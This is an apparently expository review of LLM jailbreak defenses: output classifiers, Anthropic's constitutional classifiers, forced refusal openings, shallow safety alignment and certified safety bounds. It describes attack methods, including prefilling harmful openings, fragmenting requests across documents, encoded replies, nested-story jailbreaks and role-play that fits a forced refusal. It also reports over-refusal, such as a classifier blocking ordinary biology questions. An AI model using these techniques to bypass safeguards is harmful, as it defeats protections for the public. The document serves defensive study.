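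After every token, the reply classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software stops the reply. During training, the estimate after token k gradually becomes the highest score so far,

p_k = max over j ≤ k of σ(z_j),

where z_j is the classifier's raw score at token j and σ converts it to a probability. This matches how the system works in use: one high score ends the reply, and later low scores cannot restart it.

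Sharma and colleagues estimated each part's contribution using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16 percent of these prompts, and one with safety training to about 14 percent. Adding the prompt classifier reduced the rate to 2 percent, and adding the reply classifier as well reduced it to 0.5 percent. The reply classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers that the prompt classifier missed. If s were 0.75 for a detector with GCD's recall on ToxicChat and h were 0.5, total harm would fall from 13.7 to 3.4 percent. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower set of dangers. In the same example, checking replies would reduce harm by about ten percentage points, while making every forced refusal perfect would reduce it by at most a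 few.

Stopping a reply midway, unlike sending a fixed message instead, lets the user see whatever came before the stop. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. A reply could give away most of the answer before the classifier fired, and the attack would still count as stopped.

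The software that stops the response also has to work. During tests of the first system, one participant seemed to have found an attack that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had fired. A forced opening and a fixed message also depend on correct software.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost and how well they held up

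The first version refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too cautious for public use. Sharma and colleagues had prioritized robustness, and the filter did well on that measure. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom they estimate 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody had submitted a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

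An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, was practical to use. It increased refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent, but it could still be broken. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions that a bounty program for the first generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

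Further attacks exposed a flaw in checking the prompt and the reply separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a long document and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model reply in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks also make the model less capable, to varying degrees. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another.

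Their solution is an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. On its own, it used 50 percent more compute than the previous system, so they put a much lighter check in front of it. This check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the model already computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads only to a closer look. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The scores of the probe and the larger classifier on attacks were also less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the two checks make somewhat different mistakes.

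Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
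| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the lower cost. The final system adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running the model.

Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary describes an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 comes from the 2025 test, which used different classifiers and thresholds. In the direct comparison, the previous system refused 0.073 percent of traffic, so the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate ones.

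The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. If the final system were as easy to break as the previous one, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The attackers, questions and bounties also varied between tests. No attack on the final system elicited answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The same was true of the two-classifier system in the bounty program, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

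### Passing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic has since added an action that doesn't fit any of the four. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the software passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic says the user pays for this second reply separately, at Opus 5's rates.

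Switching to a weaker model guarantees that the stronger model doesn't answer. The weaker model may still write something harmful, so q is not zero, but it has less knowledge that could be dangerous. Switching also causes users less trouble than a refusal when a crude detector flags ordinary questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. A fixed refusal message would have left everyone who asked such a question without an answer. Instead, they got one from a model that is good enough for most of them. An update in August 2026 reduced the number of switches by about 85 percent, but Fable 5 still hands over requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work.

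### What a certified bound assumes

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, seek a mathematical guarantee about the reply itself by combining a guard model with a statistical bound on risk. The guard checks each claim, roughly a sentence, as the language model completes it. If a claim looks too risky, the software deletes it and has the model write another. If the model gets stuck, the software adds random noise to the model's stored intermediate results to change what it writes next.

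The bound concerns a quantity that the guard defines. For a prompt x and a reply y, the risk is

R(x, y) = 1 − G(safe | x, y),

where G is the probability that the guard assigns to the reply being safe. The operator runs the system on N sample prompts and computes the average risk. A standard inequality then gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Kang and colleagues state the theorem as if it applied to each reply, but their proof bounds the average risk over prompts of the same kind. An individual reply can be much worse than the average.

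A simple case shows how much depends on the guard. Suppose it assigns zero risk to all of 300 sample replies, and δ is 0.05. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 percent. Now suppose that the guard is broken and assigns zero risk to everything, including bomb-making instructions. The calculation is the same, and the system earns the same certificate of about 1 percent. For a guard that simply accepts or rejects replies,

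P(harmful) ≤ P(guard rejects) + P(harmful and guard accepts).

The certificate limits only the first term. The second term is the guard's own error rate, which human judges, or at least a different model, must measure separately.

The experiments do not fill this gap. By default, Kang and colleagues use the same guard model to filter the replies and to score the results. Because the software rewrites claims until the guard accepts them, we should expect low risk scores. Average risk stayed below the certified limit of 10 percent in every configuration, which confirms the statistics but not the safety of the text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard, and that new kinds of requests or attacks can invalidate it. The second problem is serious in practice, because attackers deliberately look for prompts unlike those in the sample.

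A related bound covers the opposite error. Einbinder and colleagues remove any next token after which the chance of a safe ending falls below a threshold c, and prove a limit on the share of safe replies this alters. If every prompt had a 99 percent chance of a safe reply and c were 0.1, the method would alter at most about 0.11 percent of safe replies. If the chance were 50 percent, the limit would be 11 percent. The proof requires the true probability of a safe ending, which nobody knows. The limit may not hold with an estimate, so they choose the threshold using a separate set of safe replies.

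A fixed message gives a stronger certificate than any of these, one that holds for each flagged prompt and needs no guard to judge the text. But a guard that reads replies can also catch harmful replies to unflagged prompts, which a fixed message does not cover.

### The case for letting the model write the rest

The main argument against fixed messages is that people dislike them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious, such as one for classic jokes. Participants imagined an assigned motive, such as compiling a coffee-table book or finding jokes to turn against a particular group. They saw one of five kinds of reply and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration.

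Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Bare refusals did worst. Refusals that gave a reason did somewhat better, especially on transparency, and so did refusals that offered a safer topic. The best alternative to a full answer was what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a general answer that leaves out details the user could act on. It lowered ratings of positive qualities less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

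This gives forced openings some advantage over a bare fixed message, because a model that has to start with "Sorry, I can't" can still give a reason or suggest something else. But neither method can produce partial compliance, the most popular alternative, because it by definition contains no statement of refusal. An operator can also write a reason into a fixed message, such as "This service doesn't answer questions about making explosives", and keep q at zero. Zheng and colleagues did not test such stock explanations, which would probably rate between a bare refusal and one that fits the request.

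The study is a limited guide to design. All participants were in the United States, they judged single replies that the researchers had prepared in advance, and nobody could check whether they stayed in character. More importantly, the study measured what users like. User preference alone doesn't justify giving a full answer, because someone planning an attack would also prefer one.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue that choosing between answering and refusing, which depends on guessing the user's intent, works badly for questions with both good and bad uses. For these questions, a general answer is safe but a detailed one may not be. They instead train the model to give the most helpful reply that the safety rules allow. In tests with GPT-5, this made replies to such questions safer, the remaining failures less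 severe and the model more helpful.

Chiniya and colleagues cite this work to support their complaint that fine-tuned models refuse too many harmless requests, yet their own method forces the kind of refusal this work argues against. For a model with this training, a preset "Sorry, I can't" may replace a safe and useful answer with a worse one. Safe completions offer no guarantee, however, because they depend on the model's training, which later fine-tuning can undo.

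How much users' preferences should count depends on how often the detector is wrong. Out of 100,000 harmless prompts, GCD would flag about 2,700 at the error rate in its main ToxicChat results, and about 20,000 at the rates for the Qwen3 models. Turning that many people away with a stock sentence would be hard to justify. Anthropic's newest classifiers, which target only a few extreme dangers, would flag about 50, few enough that an operator could reasonably end the reply outright.

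## Whether the first words decide the rest of the reply

A fixed refusal message makes q zero by definition. After a forced opening, q depends on the model, and the main evidence on its size comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues on two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They tested the base version of each model, which has no safety training, and the chat version built from it. They gave all four the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, which cover 11 kinds of misuse. They started each reply with one of five refusal openings, or with nothing, and the model wrote the rest at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.6. GPT-4 graded the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

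| Preset opening | Llama-2-7B, base | Llama-2-7B, chat | Gemma-7B, base | Gemma-7B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |

The longest opening, at five words, cut base Llama's harmful replies by 97 percent and base Gemma's by 99 percent, without any change to the models' weights. With the shorter opening "I cannot," base Llama still gave harmful answers to about 54 of the 330 instructions.

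The zeros for the chat models are limited evidence that forcing an opening prevents harmful replies. Llama's chat model gave no harmful replies even without a forced opening, and Gemma's gave about seven, so forcing had almost nothing to prevent. The instructions were also plain requests with no jailbreak. Zero harmful replies out of 330 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.9 percent on similar prompts.

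These rates directly estimate q for this set of prompts. It is between 1.0 and 16.4 percent for the base models and close to zero for the chat models. Suppose a detector with GCD's recall on ToxicChat, 0.727, guarded base Llama. (It couldn't be GCD itself, because gradient detection depends on safety training.) The missed prompts would contribute 0.273 × 0.686, or 18.7 percentage points of harm. The flagged prompts would add 11.9 points with "I cannot" and 1.5 with "I apologize, but I cannot". Total harm would be about 31 percent with the first refusal and 20 percent with the second, compared with 69 percent with no safeguard.

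Replies that GPT-4 graded 4 counted as harmless here, so a standard that counted them as harmful would give higher values of q. A low rate also does not mean that the model kept refusing, because a base model that produced irrelevant text after "I cannot" would have scored as harmless too.

### Why a refusal tends to continue, and why wording matters

Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request. Qi and colleagues argue that a model learns this pattern in pre-training, before any safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) supports this with results from three base models. Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused between 15 and 48 percent of harmful requests with no safety training and no forced opening.

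Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency token by token in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a ready-made refusal and a ready-made harmful answer, and recorded the probability that base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off at what they describe as around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose, where many different words could come next. The same rise occurred with the harmful answers, so the tendency that sustains a refusal also sustains a harmful answer once one has begun.

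Some openings leave more plausible continuations than others. "I apologize" could lead to "for the delay, here is the guide". Adding "but I cannot" rules out most such continuations, and the share of harmful replies falls from 14.4 to 2.1 percent in Llama and from 14.1 to 1.0 percent in Gemma. Similarly, "I cannot" could lead to "stress enough how important gloves are". Extending it to "I cannot fulfill" leaves little that makes sense except "your request", and the share of harmful replies falls by about two thirds in both models.

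An opening's wording matters as well as its length. "I cannot" and "I apologize" are both two words long, but the apology did slightly better on Llama and clearly worse on Gemma. An operator who wants a low q would have to test openings on the model they use.

This matters for GCD because its description does not specify how much text the software inserts. Qi and colleagues did not test "Sorry, I can't", but it is close in meaning to "I apologize, but I cannot", which they did test. If the software inserts only "Sorry,", the nearest tested opening is "I apologize". Its q is about seven times that of the longer opening on base Llama and fourteen times on base Gemma.

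### Shallow safety alignment

If a few preset words make a base model nearly as safe as a chat model, then safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to produce those words. Qi and colleagues looked for evidence that it does, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)),

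where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero if P and Q are identical. With only two possible tokens, if training raised the probability of one from 5 to 95 percent, the divergence would be 2.65. If training raised it from 50 to 55 percent, the divergence would be 0.005.

Here P is the chat model's distribution for the next token and Q is the base model's. A chat model would rarely write a harmful answer itself, so to compare the two models deep into one, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer the 330 instructions. They fed each answer to both models one token at a time and computed the divergence at every position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

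An extreme case shows why this is a weakness. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training could reduce this product to 0 by setting the first factor to 0 and leaving the second at 1. The model would then appear safe when it sampled its own first token, but it would give the harmful answer whenever that token was supplied in some other way.

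Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave a harmful reply in 42.1 percent of cases after 5 prefilled tokens and in 57.0 percent after 40. So the opening words can move even a safety-trained model toward refusing or complying. Several defenses use this by forcing or favoring a single early token. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the early tokens most.

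Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on the first few tokens of a reply to the data. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it generated itself. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

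Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical explanation. Training changes a prediction by changing the logits, but small changes in the logits barely affect the softmax's output when one token already has nearly all the probability. They measure this sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the softmax's matrix of derivatives and show that it is at most √(1 − p²), where p is the probability of the expected next token. At p = 0.99, the limit is 0.14. They argue that because a base model can already continue a refusal confidently, training has little to change beyond the first few tokens. But at the measured p of around 0.5, the limit is 0.87, which restricts very little. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a soft version of their assumption about the base model's confidence.

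*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) emphasizes the structure of training more. Every later prediction depends on the early tokens, so parameters that affect early positions receive training signals from many parts of the reply.

Training can make a model less likely to continue a harmful answer that has already been started. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The rate of harmful replies fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent when 5 tokens were prefilled, and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent when 40 were prefilled.

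### What newer models change

Llama-2 and Gemma-7B date from 2023 and 2024, and there are several reasons to doubt that their values of q hold for current models. One is that refusals have become less uniform. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified how a range of models decline harmful requests. It found that 70 percent of refusals included an ethical reason and 23 percent included no reason, while some older models often used a template.

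A bigger concern is training like OpenAI's safe completion, which rewards a model for giving whatever help is safe. A model trained this way may often write "I can't help with that, but" and then several useful paragraphs. A refusal opening would then be a weaker sign that the reply contains no help, and q would depend on how well the model judges which help is safe.

Safety training may also now affect more of the reply than it used to. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before answering, and reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high well into the reply on safety prompts and low on general ones. The high divergence shows that training changed the later predictions, but not that it made them safer.

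The first words still separate refusals from answers in newer models. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), the token "I" opens the large majority of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and computer security, and almost none of its answers. The same is true of "I" and "As" together for Qwen3-8B. Of the 91 refusals that Howard and colleagues collected from Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful prompts, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I".

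But the models produced these refusals unaided, so the opening words may reflect the model's internal state more than they determine the rest of the reply. In seven models, Howard and colleagues used internal activations at the end of the prompt, before the reply began, to predict almost perfectly whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. A preset opening matters most on prompts where those activations predict an answer. How safely a model continues its own refusals is therefore weak evidence about q, which can be measured only in experiments that force the opening words.

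In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a replication on newer models. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write "Decision: COMPLY" or "Decision: REFUSE", and then write a matching reply. At the last turn of 104 conversations that build up to a harmful request, the software replaced the model's assessment and decision with a standard text ending in REFUSE, and the model wrote only the reply. The judge, GPT-5 mini, rated every reply safe, although neither model had been trained in this format. When the software forced COMPLY instead, far fewer replies were safe.

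This result comes from attacks that often work, unlike the zeros for the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models. On a larger set of 516 conversations, with five attack methods instead of one, the two models tested here gave safe replies only 63 and 69 percent of the time when they wrote the decision themselves. Forcing the decision therefore probably prevented many harmful replies. With 104 cases, the true q could still be as high as 2.8 percent.

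The result applies only indirectly to preset refusal tokens. The model was instructed to make its reply match the decision, and the forced text was longer than "Sorry, I can't". Both models also had ordinary safety training, so the experiment didn't test a model that has lost it. The attackers also didn't know that the software would force a refusal. An attacker who knew could ask for a scene in which a chemist says "Sorry, I can't" and then explains the synthesis anyway, so that the preset words would fit the harmful answer. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues tested such prompts.

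### When a refusal turns back

A long refusal does not protect the model if the text later turns harmful. Lyu and colleagues cut refusals off at a random point, inserted the start of a harmful answer, such as "To make a bomb, you can", and let the model continue. They compared this with putting the same kind of text at the start of the reply. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with some further standard safety training. After 25 harmful tokens, the model gave a harmful reply in 76.6 percent of cases with a refusal in front and 75.3 percent without one, so the refusal made no measurable difference.

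Ma and colleagues found the same weakness after a forced REFUSE. Adding a few tokens from a real harmful answer removed most of the safety the forced decision had provided.

These tests don't measure q, because the software wrote the harmful words in both. They do show that the protection comes from the refusal opening making a turn to harmful content unlikely. If the sampler produces one anyway, the model continues from it about as readily as if it had never refused.

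Training the model to recover also helps here if the examples cover the whole reply. Lyu and colleagues trained one copy of the model to recover when the reply starts harmfully, and the insertion attack with 25 tokens still succeeded 18.4 percent of the time. The attack succeeded only 2.7 percent of the time against a copy trained on refusals with harmful text at random points.

### A proof about controlling the first token

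In the control engineering paper *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025) state that controlling only the first token, an extra one placed in front of the prompt, is enough to keep a model's output within a safe set. This claim seems stronger than what these experiments show, but it isn't about the first word of the reply. A controller adjusts the extra token's internal vector as it passes through the model, rather than choosing a word for it.

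The proof uses a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a vector. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and a feedforward network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector. Silvestre and colleagues treat depth as continuous time t and write the vectors as y_1 to y_k. Normalization keeps each vector on the surface of an ellipsoid. The controller moves y_1 with an input u, while attention and the feedforward network move the others.

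A classifier gives a toxicity score c(y_k) to the text that would result from the last vector, and the text counts as safe if the score is at most γ. The safety margin is then

h = γ − c(y_k).

The controller has to keep h from becoming negative. A standard way to do this is to ensure at all times that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the controller can always meet this condition, engineers call h a control barrier function. In this model, u has no immediate effect on dh/dt, because moving the first vector affects the last one only through attention. Silvestre and colleagues therefore impose the same kind of condition on h_1 = dh/dt + α(h), whose rate of change does depend on u.

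The theorem of Silvestre and colleagues requires the toxicity score to be a smooth function that responds to small changes in y_k everywhere outside the interior of the safe set. Both h and h_1 must start non-negative, and the controller must be able to push y_1 with unlimited strength. In every state the theorem covers, small movements of y_1 must also be able to change the motion of y_k in any direction. Silvestre and colleagues argue that this last condition holds for almost every choice of the model's attention weights.

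That argument has a gap, because it shows only that almost all weights meet the condition in one given state, whereas the theorem needs a single model that meets it in every state. No model can, as long as the toxicity score varies within the safe set. If every vector except the first is held fixed, the first vector lies on a closed, bounded surface, so its pull away from toxic text reaches a maximum at some position. Small movements from there don't change the pull to first order, so the controller has no immediate influence on the margin. If the other tokens pull harder toward toxic text than the first pulls away, the first cannot hold the last one back. A corrected theorem would need a further assumption, such as a limit on how hard the other tokens pull.

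Even a corrected theorem would guarantee only that the classifier gives a low score, and the classifier can be wrong. It would also apply to smooth motion, but a real model moves in a limited number of steps and could jump across the boundary. Silvestre and colleagues leave controller design to others and report no experiments.

The theorem doesn't conflict with the 16.4 percent of harmful replies that base Llama gave after "I cannot", because it concerns a controller rather than preset words. The proposed controller would respond to a toxicity score in every layer and for every new token, whereas preset words stay the same whatever the model writes next. This makes the controller more like a classifier that monitors the reply than a forced opening.

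## Other ways to force or favour a refusal opening

GCD inserts a refusal opening only after its detector has flagged the prompt. Four other designs rely on the model's own response to the request, without first flagging the prompt. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) raises the probability of refusal words at the start of every reply. *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts every reply with a refusal and checks how the model continues. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to begin refusals with a special token. *One Trigger Token Is Enough* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the newest design, D-STT, which forces a single word.

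| Design | What the software forces | On which prompts | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Nothing, but it makes refusal words likelier in the first two positions | All | Every token |
| Prefix Guidance | A refusal opening in a trial reply | All | The text after the opening, which decides whether the refusal stands |
| D-STT | One token | All | Everything from the second token on |
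| Refusal Tokens | A special token that stands for a refusal | Those where the model gives this token a high enough probability | That probability, and all the text the user reads |

### Raising the probability of refusal words

A successful jailbreak typically makes a word like "Sure" the most probable opening. Xu and colleagues noticed that "I", "Sorry" and "As" remain among the leading candidates, so raising their probability may be enough to bring the refusal back. They do this with a second copy of the model, called the expert, that refuses more readily. To make the expert, they ask the model 36 harmful questions twice each, keep the replies that GPT-4 classifies as refusals, and fine-tune the copy on them. The fine-tuning takes less than a minute.

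For each of the first two tokens, the software considers only candidates that both models rank highly, and extends the two rankings until they share at least five. Each candidate then gets the score

p + α(p′ − p),

where p is its probability in the original model and p′ its probability in the expert. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which makes the score 3p′ − 2p. Suppose that after a jailbreak the original model gives "Sure" 80 percent and "I" 10 percent, while the expert gives them 20 and 70. "Sure" scores −1.0 and "I" scores 1.9, so the reply begins with "I". (A negative score can't be a probability, but the main experiments used greedy decoding, where only the ranking matters.) After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

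Xu and colleagues expect harmless prompts to be safe from this because both models tend to answer them. But the original model's probability counts negatively in the score, so a word can lose even when both models rank it first. If the original model gives "Here" 90 percent and "I" 2 percent, and the expert gives them 50 percent and 20 percent, "Here" scores −0.3 and "I" scores 0.56, so a model that was about to help now has to start with "I".

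On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40 and 100 percent of the time without a defense, and at most 9 percent of the time with SafeDecoding. A reply counted as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. SafeDecoding did much worse on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model, where plain harmful requests still succeeded 66 percent of the time and a jailbreak that wraps the request in stories within stories succeeded every time.

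SafeDecoding doesn't guarantee even the first word. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as they raised top-p, because the sampler could again pick words the method had made less likely. They also report that the model refused at first and then complied in 31 of 250 replies, which is one of the few direct counts of such reversals. They call these cases rare, though 12 percent is a lot for a safety system.

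### A refusal opening used as a test

Prefix Guidance forces a refusal opening on harmless prompts too, but only in a trial reply. The model continues the opening for 50 tokens, and the reason it gives for refusing shows whether the prompt was harmful. Vicuna explains that a harmful request is unethical or illegal, but it makes up a reason for refusing a harmless one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, it apologizes and says it can't name three fitness topics because the list is incomplete.

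The model writes the forced opening for every prompt, and a small classifier reads the trial text. If the reason given for refusing concerns harm, the model finishes the refusal and the user sees it. Otherwise the software discards the trial, and the model answers the original prompt with no forced words. Whether the user sees the forced opening therefore depends on the classifier, which has its own recall r like any other detector. For the prompts it catches, q should be low, since the model has already written 50 tokens explaining what is wrong with the request.

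The forced opening differs from model to model. Zhao and colleagues tried several lengths of each model's usual refusal on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and kept the one that led to the fewest wrong explanations. The chosen opening was "I'm sorry, but I cannot" for Vicuna, "I'm sorry, but I cannot encourage anyone to" for Guanaco (another 2023 model), and just "I" for Llama-2.

The average attack success rate across five jailbreaks, again measured by searching for refusal phrases, fell from 94.4 to 12.8 percent on Vicuna, from 89.6 to 16 percent on Guanaco and from 8.8 to 0.8 percent on Llama-2. One attack, ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and hides it in a task such as completing a story, still succeeded 54 percent of the time on Vicuna.

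The Guanaco figure is probably too favorable. Under the nested-stories attack, 88 percent of its replies contained a refusal phrase, but GPT-4o mini gave the replies an average harm grade of 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even if every reply without such a phrase got a 5, the rest would still have averaged about 2.9, which means that many replies contained both a refusal and something harmful.

### One forced word

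Gu and colleagues looked for what successful jailbreak defenses have in common. Llama-2-7B-Chat began all its refusals of plain harmful requests with "I". When they added each of four jailbreak defenses, including SafeDecoding, at least 98 percent of the model's refusals still began with "I". The researchers concluded that these defenses work by getting the model to produce its usual first word, which software can insert directly.

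To set up D-STT, an operator collects 72 of the model's refusals and counts how often each first token occurs. For every prompt, the software draws the first token according to these frequencies, and the model writes the rest. For Llama-2, the token is "I". Vicuna's refusals in the paper begin with "As" or "I", so its forced token is partly random, though the temperature does not affect the draw.

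A reply that opens with "I" can still either refuse or comply. In one example from Gu and colleagues, a user asks how to wrap a present, and the reply begins "I'm glad you asked!" and then gives instructions. The model therefore still selects between refusing and complying, but one token later than it otherwise would. D-STT treats every prompt as flagged, so in the notation of the earlier sections, r = 1 and total harm is q.

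Even so, an opening "I" strongly suggests a refusal. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token is "Here", at 0.26. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that "The" and "To" together open 59 percent of the replies in which Llama-3.1-8B doesn't refuse. Forcing a reply to begin with "I" therefore rules out the most natural ways to start an answer.

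To test how much of the effect is due to the word itself, Gu and colleagues forced the model to open with "Hi", which fits a refusal and an answer equally well. They then attacked it with PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works. On Vicuna, "Hi" cut the attack success rate from 88 to 46 percent, and D-STT cut it to 6 percent, so about half of the benefit came from keeping the model from opening with something like "Sure". On Llama-2, the rate was 18 percent with "Hi" and zero with D-STT.

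Gu and colleagues also tested D-STT against an attacker who knows about the forced token and forbids the words that usually follow it, such as "cannot", "apologize" and "am". The attack never succeeded, but it was weak even without a defense, with a success rate of 32 percent on Vicuna and zero on Llama-2. A better-informed attacker could ask for a first-person account of how someone made a drug, so that "I started by" would be a natural opening. Gu and colleagues didn't test such requests.

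### Results on newer models

SafeDecoding and Prefix Guidance are now mainly of historical interest as defenses, because their designers tested them only on models from 2023. Gu and colleagues compared both with D-STT on those models and on three from 2024. GPT-4 graded each reply for harm from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the table shows the average score across eight kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | No defense | SafeDecoding | Prefix Guidance | D-STT |
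|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.92 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.86 | 1.73 | 2.37 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | – | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.02 | – | 1.70 | 1.69 |

SafeDecoding has no score on the last two models because it often ended the reply immediately, before the model had written anything useful.

D-STT has the lowest harm in every row, but it protects the three newer models much less well than Vicuna and Llama-2. On the newer models, between 15 and 17 percent of the jailbreak prompts still got a reply without a refusal phrase. On Llama-3.1, PAIR succeeded on 16 percent of prompts with D-STT and 12 percent without it, although a difference of two prompts in fifty could be chance. A much simpler defense, which adds a few sentences before and after the user's prompt reminding the model to answer responsibly, reduced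 the average harm on Llama-3.1 to 1.30, lower than D-STT did.

Later studies report different results for SafeDecoding. On Qwen2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues found that it cut the average success rate of their jailbreaks from 51 to 29 percent. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different set of attacks on the same model and found almost no benefit: the share of attacks blocked rose from 31.0 to 32.7 percent. On Mistral-7B, it rose from 12.3 to 19.3 percent. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared defenses on two recent models and likewise found that their effectiveness depends heavily on the model and the attack.

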